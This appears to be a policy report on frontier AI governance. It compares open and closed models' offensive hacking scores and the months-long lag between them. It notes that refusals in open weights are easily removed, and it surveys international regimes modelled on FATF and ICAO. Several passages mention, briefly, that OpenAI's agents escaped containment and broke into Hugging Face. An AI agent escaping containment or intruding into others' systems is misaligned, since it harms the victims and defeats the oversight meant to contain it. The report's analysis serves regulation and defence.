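| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The 76 percent figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure what they could do, so those models would have refused ordinary customers more often.

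The British institute AISI converted such scores into a lag in months by finding the earliest closed model that performed about as well as each open one. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June, matched a closed model from February on 70 short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on the network attack. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025.

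Other estimates are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability on par with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 solved some long hacking scenarios that closed models had first solved in early 2026.

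K3.1 Pro looks closer than that on ordinary work. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 65.7 percent on a set of programming tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent. But public benchmarks can make open models look better than they are. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90 percent. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 80 percent. Import AI (2026) also suggests that open models can look strong but sometimes generalize less well.

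The best open models probably trail the best released closed ones by four to eight months, with a smaller gap in routine programming and possibly a larger one in difficult cyberattacks. They are further behind the models that closed developers have not yet released.

The safeguards on open models are a weaker barrier to misuse than the capability gap. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals.

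Moonshot tried a more durable approach with K3.1 Pro, removing cybersecurity data from its training. Metro Libre reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, which still leaves it quite capable. Someone with suitable data and enough chips could also train some of the missing skill back in.

### Do foreign models make domestic rules pointless?

If Congress requires American developers to block help with cyberattacks, an attacker can download a Chinese model instead, so the rule seems to cost American companies money without preventing anything. It could backfire if honest security researchers, tired of refusals, also switch to models with weaker safeguards. In the three-state illustration, an unregulated foreign developer reduced protection against weakest-link risks to zero. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models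 are only five to seven months behind frontier models. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that this narrow gap could complicate regulators' efforts.

The argument depends on the foreign model being able to do the same damage. In July, K3 never took full control of a target on ExploitBench, while the leading closed models often did. The most dangerous abilities have so far appeared first in closed models. Domestic rules cover those models during the period when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

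The delay before open models catch up with closed ones helps only if defenders use it. In April 2026, AISI saw one of the largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models. If open models followed four to seven months later, they would have reached that level between August and November. AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict whether open models will match that jump, but companies should not count on having much longer. A few months is enough time to fix many software flaws but much too short to develop and stockpile a new vaccine, so the delay helps less against biological weapons.

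Open models can also help defenders. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face used them to fight off OpenAI's agents in July. That intrusion also shows the argument's biggest weakness, because the agents belonged to an American company and no Chinese release would have made their escape less dangerous. Rules on containing agents, securing unreleased weights and reporting incidents are worth having whatever Moonshot publishes. The argument is strongest against rules that only stop customers from getting help they could find elsewhere, and even those rules can gain some time.

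Governments can also regulate the companies that host open models. Few people can run K3.1 Pro at home. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and just holding them in memory requires at least ten Nvidia H200 chips. Most users will therefore go through a cloud company, which a government can require to check its customers, monitor for attacks and cut off abusers. Moonshot's license already requires larger hosts to identify themselves to Moonshot.

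A determined attacker could still rent chips under a false name or use a host in another country. One long attempt at the network attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, according to AISI, so price will not stop many people. Rules on hosts should therefore do more to prevent fraud and petty hacking than to prevent a single catastrophic attack.

### Chip controls and limits on hosting

American export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced processors out of China. The controls have probably limited the size of Chinese training runs, which have stayed well below SB 53's threshold, but they have not kept Chinese developers more than about eight months behind. Xinhua reports that Moonshot raised its computing efficiency by 250 percent with K3 despite limited hardware, and The Standard reports that some Chinese developers use data centers abroad to get advanced chips. Meituan trained a trillion-parameter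 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (People's Daily, 2026).

The controls may also have encouraged open releases. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua argues in Global Times' *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that chip restrictions pushed Chinese companies toward cheaper, more efficient models, which they publish to attract developers. Companies had other reasons to publish, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed. The gap might be smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure by how much.

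There is less evidence about limits on hosting, but they could affect a lot of use. According to People's Daily, customers sent Chinese models 119.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, through the American platform OpenRouter in one week of November. If the United States barred its companies from hosting these models, much of that traffic could move to hosts in other countries. Letting American hosts continue if they monitor their customers would keep more of it where regulators can see it.

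## Proposals for an international minimum standard

The United States can decide which Chinese models its companies may host, but it cannot make China regulate its developers more strictly, and no foreign government can make Congress pass a frontier AI law. No world regulator can order either country to act, and the major powers are unlikely to create one. Countries could still agree on a minimum standard and penalize noncompliance, roughly as they already do in banking and aviation.

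### Certifying governments

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify governments, not companies or models. It would work like this:

1. A founding group of countries agrees on minimum rules for frontier AI.
2. Each country puts the rules into its own law, and its own regulator enforces them.
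3. The IAIO checks the law and its enforcement, and certifies the country if both are adequate.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also stop exporting advanced chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

The report outlines a minimum standard with three kinds of license. Developers would need one for each model above a threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, and another for the company. Data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a license, and they would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

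International penalties are often weak because each government hopes another will impose them and accept the lost trade. The IAIO could avoid this by making both trade bans a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the system could also collapse quickly, because if one or two large markets left, the other members would have less reason to stay.

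Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from AI exports, and its lax rules attract business worth another $2 billion. If members buy 60 percent of the exports, losing certification costs the country $6 billion, so it has good reason to tighten its rules. If they buy only 10 percent, it loses $1 billion and does better by staying lax, unless the chip ban would cost it more than another $1 billion. The founding group therefore needs a large share of the market or of the chip supply.

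The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell which model wrote the software in a car, and a product built on downloaded open weights may carry no sign of where the weights came from. The ban also wouldn't affect a developer that sells nothing and keeps its model for its own research. Only the chip ban could hurt that developer, and it would stop working once the developer had bought all the chips it needed.

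### Money laundering and the grey list

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes 40 recommendations, and teams of experts assess how well each country follows them. Countries that have serious faults but promise to fix them go on its "grey list". Its blacklist is for countries that don't cooperate, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

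According to *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019), grey-listing works because banks and investors treat a listing as a warning and may pull their money out. The listing itself doesn't legally restrict anyone's transactions.

The first FATF blacklist, in June 2000, led jurisdictions to change their laws very quickly. FATF members had threatened measures ranging from financial warnings to full economic sanctions. Nershi (2021), in *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, counts 15 listed jurisdictions. The four largest offshore financial centers soon met every demand, seven others made major concessions, three did enough to avoid sanctions, and only Nauru moved too slowly.

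The evidence on capital flows is more mixed. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) reviews earlier studies by Kudrle, Collin and colleagues, and Morse before giving its own estimate. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) provides a newer estimate.

| Study | What it examined | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | Bank flows in 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect |
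| Collin and colleagues | International payments, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received |
| Morse | Bank inflows in 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Down about 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows in 89 mostly emerging and developing economies, 2000–2017 | Down by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | Down by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, the last two estimates mean losing about $1.9 billion a quarter or $325–650 million a quarter. They measure somewhat different things, because Lagarda and Verastegui try to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done in anticipation. Banks also have many other lists and detailed information about individual customers, which may explain why some studies find no effect. A listing probably does cost a country money, but the speed of the changes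 in 2000 suggests that fear of that loss can be enough to prompt change.

### Compliance on paper

Passing a law is much easier than enforcing it. FATF (2022) reported that 76 percent of countries had adequate laws, up from 36 percent in 2012. But of the 120 countries it had assessed, 97 percent had only low or moderate success at preventing money laundering in the private sector. It criticized many governments for taking a "tick box" approach.

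Rich countries have this problem too. Nershi cites field experiments that tested whether companies screened customers as the rules require. The compliance rate was 30 percent in the United States and 52 percent in Britain.

A government could game AI certification in the same way by copying California's SB 53 without hiring anyone to read the safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries from S down to D, shows how hard this is to avoid. A country can earn a B on AI agents just for having policies about them, though it needs regulatory action for an A. The assessment of cross-border enforcement relies on public searches, which can find a published law more easily than they can show that a regulator is inactive.

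### Who pays for being listed

*FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (Business Standard, 2026) names 22 jurisdictions on the FATF's grey list in February 2026. Two joined and two left in June, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and four left in October, leaving 18. These include Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen. None is an FATF member country, although two members, Turkey and South Africa, have been on the list in recent years.

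Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies. After a country fixed the fault and left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows came back, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

Many of these countries can't afford a good regulator. In the least developed countries, assessors rated effectiveness as low for 84 percent of the results they examined, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The FATF agreed in October to tailor its assessments for countries with little capacity, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* reported.

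Trager and colleagues would let a small country ask the IAIO to inspect companies on its behalf. A simpler remedy would be to require certification only of countries that host frontier developers or very large data centers. A country whose factories only use someone else's model would do little to undermine the standard, and its lack of an AI regulator is not much of a reason to block its exports.

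### Aviation audits and bans

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee airlines, airports and air traffic control. If a government's oversight is too weak to enforce the minimum standards, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". It then gives all its members the details so that they can act, according to ICAO's *Safety audit results*.

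Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), governments have to recognize one another's aircraft and pilot certificates only if the rules they were issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards. This form of equivalence lets a government that distrusts another's oversight keep that country's airlines out, although ICAO itself cannot ground a plane or close a route.

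Thailand's experience in aviation shows how countries can enforce an international minimum standard. After Thailand did poorly in a safety audit in early 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) announced a significant safety concern in June, and in December the United States barred Thai airlines from adding routes there. Thailand set up a new regulator and checked its airlines again. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the American restriction lasted until 2025.

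The European Union went further with Indonesia, banning all its airlines in 2007 after several crashes. It readmitted the first airlines in 2009 and lifted the rest of the ban in 2018. The bans gave both countries a strong reason to improve, but it is hard to say how much they achieved, because Indonesia also had to respond to the crashes themselves.

The audits have not brought every country up to the minimum. Countries audited from 2022 to 2024 met an average of 68.67 percent of the requirements, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. They scored lowest, 57 percent, on fixing safety problems they already knew about. In 2025, auditors recorded 2,862 faults, countries resolved 985, and seven audits or other visits were postponed, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026).

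Technical help can matter as much as a ban. Trager and colleagues report that after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there and helped resolve a significant safety concern.

### What AI lacks

| | Money laundering | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | 40 recommendations | Detailed technical rules and standard audit questions | None |
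| What inspectors can see | Bank records and prosecutions | Aircraft, crews and accidents | Data centers, but little of what happens inside them |
| What major powers share | A wish to stop crime and terrorism | A need for safe flights between them | Fear of disaster, but also a race to lead |
| Cost of failing | Banks and investors may withdraw | Airlines may lose routes | None yet |

The lack of a standard is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. The state laws, the EU code and the federal bills already share several duties. Countries could start with duties to report incidents and protect model weights, since neither depends on an agreed safety test.

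The major powers' rivalry is harder to overcome. As Trager and colleagues point out, countries with nuclear weapons all wanted to stop others from getting them, which made it easier to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. In AI, each leading country would like to inspect its rival's laboratories and keep the rival out of its own. The United States and China both have reason to fear terrorists using powerful open models, but China also gains influence by publishing such models.

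Military projects are another gap. Trager and colleagues leave them out because they expect arms control to be slower. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defense and national security recur in the countries it covers, and that the rules for exempt projects are often unpublished. A government could therefore keep its certificate while moving its riskiest work to the defense ministry.

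### Checking what other countries do

Proposals for verification mostly start with chips, because a large data center is easier to find than a dangerous model. The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have governments report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips. Inspectors could check the declared sites and look for secret ones. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would build reporting into the hardware, so that chips send figures on their use directly to an international agency.

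*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests starting with remote monitoring protected by cryptography and later letting inspectors run tests in data centers. Trager and colleagues cite a method by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and an inspector repeats small parts of the training to check whether the snapshots match.

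Whether counting chips can catch a training run depends on how many chips the run needs. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A run of 10^26 operations would take about eight years on 1,000 of these chips and about a month on 100,000, so a developer would struggle to hide a run of that size in a small building.

However, a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on only about ten advanced chips, so inspectors would have little chance of finding someone who was merely running a stolen or downloaded model. A chip count also would not show whether a developer contains its agents properly. OpenAI's agents could have broken into Hugging Face from a data center whose operator had declared every chip.

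For such risks, inspectors need people inside the companies or access to their records. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes self-reporting as the least intrusive option and reviews of how governments regulate, such as those by the FATF and ICAO, as somewhat more intrusive. If a government trusts another's regulator, it can rely on that regulator's inspections. The United States and China lack that trust, so they might begin with chip counts and incident reports.

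### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would put AI at the center of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He pointed to the small working groups the G20 set up in the 2008 financial crisis, which agreed on principles for each country to implement (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026).

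On November 30, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four parts, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists:

- humans keep control of AI systems and can intervene;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
- independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks;
- AI benefits the public.

Britain's AI Security Institute is expected to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Leaders would then try to agree on the compact in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027. That is after the summer of 2027, when Wiblin thinks AI systems might begin to build their own successors. The schedule is still fast by international standards. The FATF, for example, took eleven years to publish its first blacklist.

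The outline includes neither certification nor trade penalties, so for now the compact would depend on each government's willingness to carry it out. The G20's members account for 85 percent of world GDP (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026), about the same share as the FATF's members. But the G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. When asked whether Britain could bring Washington and Beijing together on AI, Burnham said it "feels challenging" (Hornung, *Burnham*, 2026).

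Britain also has no binding law on frontier AI. Its institute tests models with companies' cooperation, and Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. Britain's position is weaker because it would be asking other governments for independent checks that its own law doesn't require.

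South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to assess and reduce their risks. It can apply to foreign companies whose models affect people in Korea. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties. An international minimum standard would have to specify how strong enforcement must be, or a country could meet it with a fine too small to deter a large company.

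### What Washington and Beijing have written down

In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

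US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America did not find this commitment in any written statement released after the talks. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower written promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of this sets a standard for developers or lets either country check on the other. The incident channel may be the most useful part, because it doesn't require the two countries to agree on what makes a model safe. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick message could keep the Chinese government from mistaking it for an attack. But the US government can pass on only what it knows, and federal law still doesn't require incident reports.

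### Would a few countries be enough?

An agreement can begin with a small group of countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) started with 16 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest beginning "with just a few major players".

Computing power is concentrated enough to make an international minimum standard plausible. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity it identified and China about 15 percent, although its data covered at most a fifth of the world total. Advanced chips also depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea, and machines from the Netherlands and Japan.

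Together, the United States and those suppliers could deny chips to almost any country that refused the minimum. That would probably be enough to stop a small country from becoming a haven for careless developers. It would work less well on China, which already does without the best American chips. To influence China, they would have to offer to restore some access if it adopted safety rules, but the United States restricts chips mainly to keep its lead.

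A group without the United States would be weaker still. Europe, Britain, South Korea and Japan could set conditions for selling models in their markets, as the EU does now. But they could not control how American companies develop models, and the United States might impose tariffs on them if they tried.

For weakest-link risks such as a model escaping, the group would need both the United States and China. The chip suppliers would also have to join, to keep developers from moving elsewhere. Britain and the EU could contribute testing expertise and a large market. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a similar core of the United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips.

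The United States would have trouble qualifying for its own group, because it has no general federal AI law for an inspector to certify and the state laws leave gaps. Unless Congress acted first, the founders would have to exempt the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, or set the minimum standard low enough for the country to qualify.

Taiwan would also need a place in any agreement on chips, but China would object to treating it as a state. ICAO, as a UN agency, excludes Taiwan. The FATF's regional body for Asia admits it as "Chinese Taipei", so an informal network might include Taiwan more easily than a treaty organization would.
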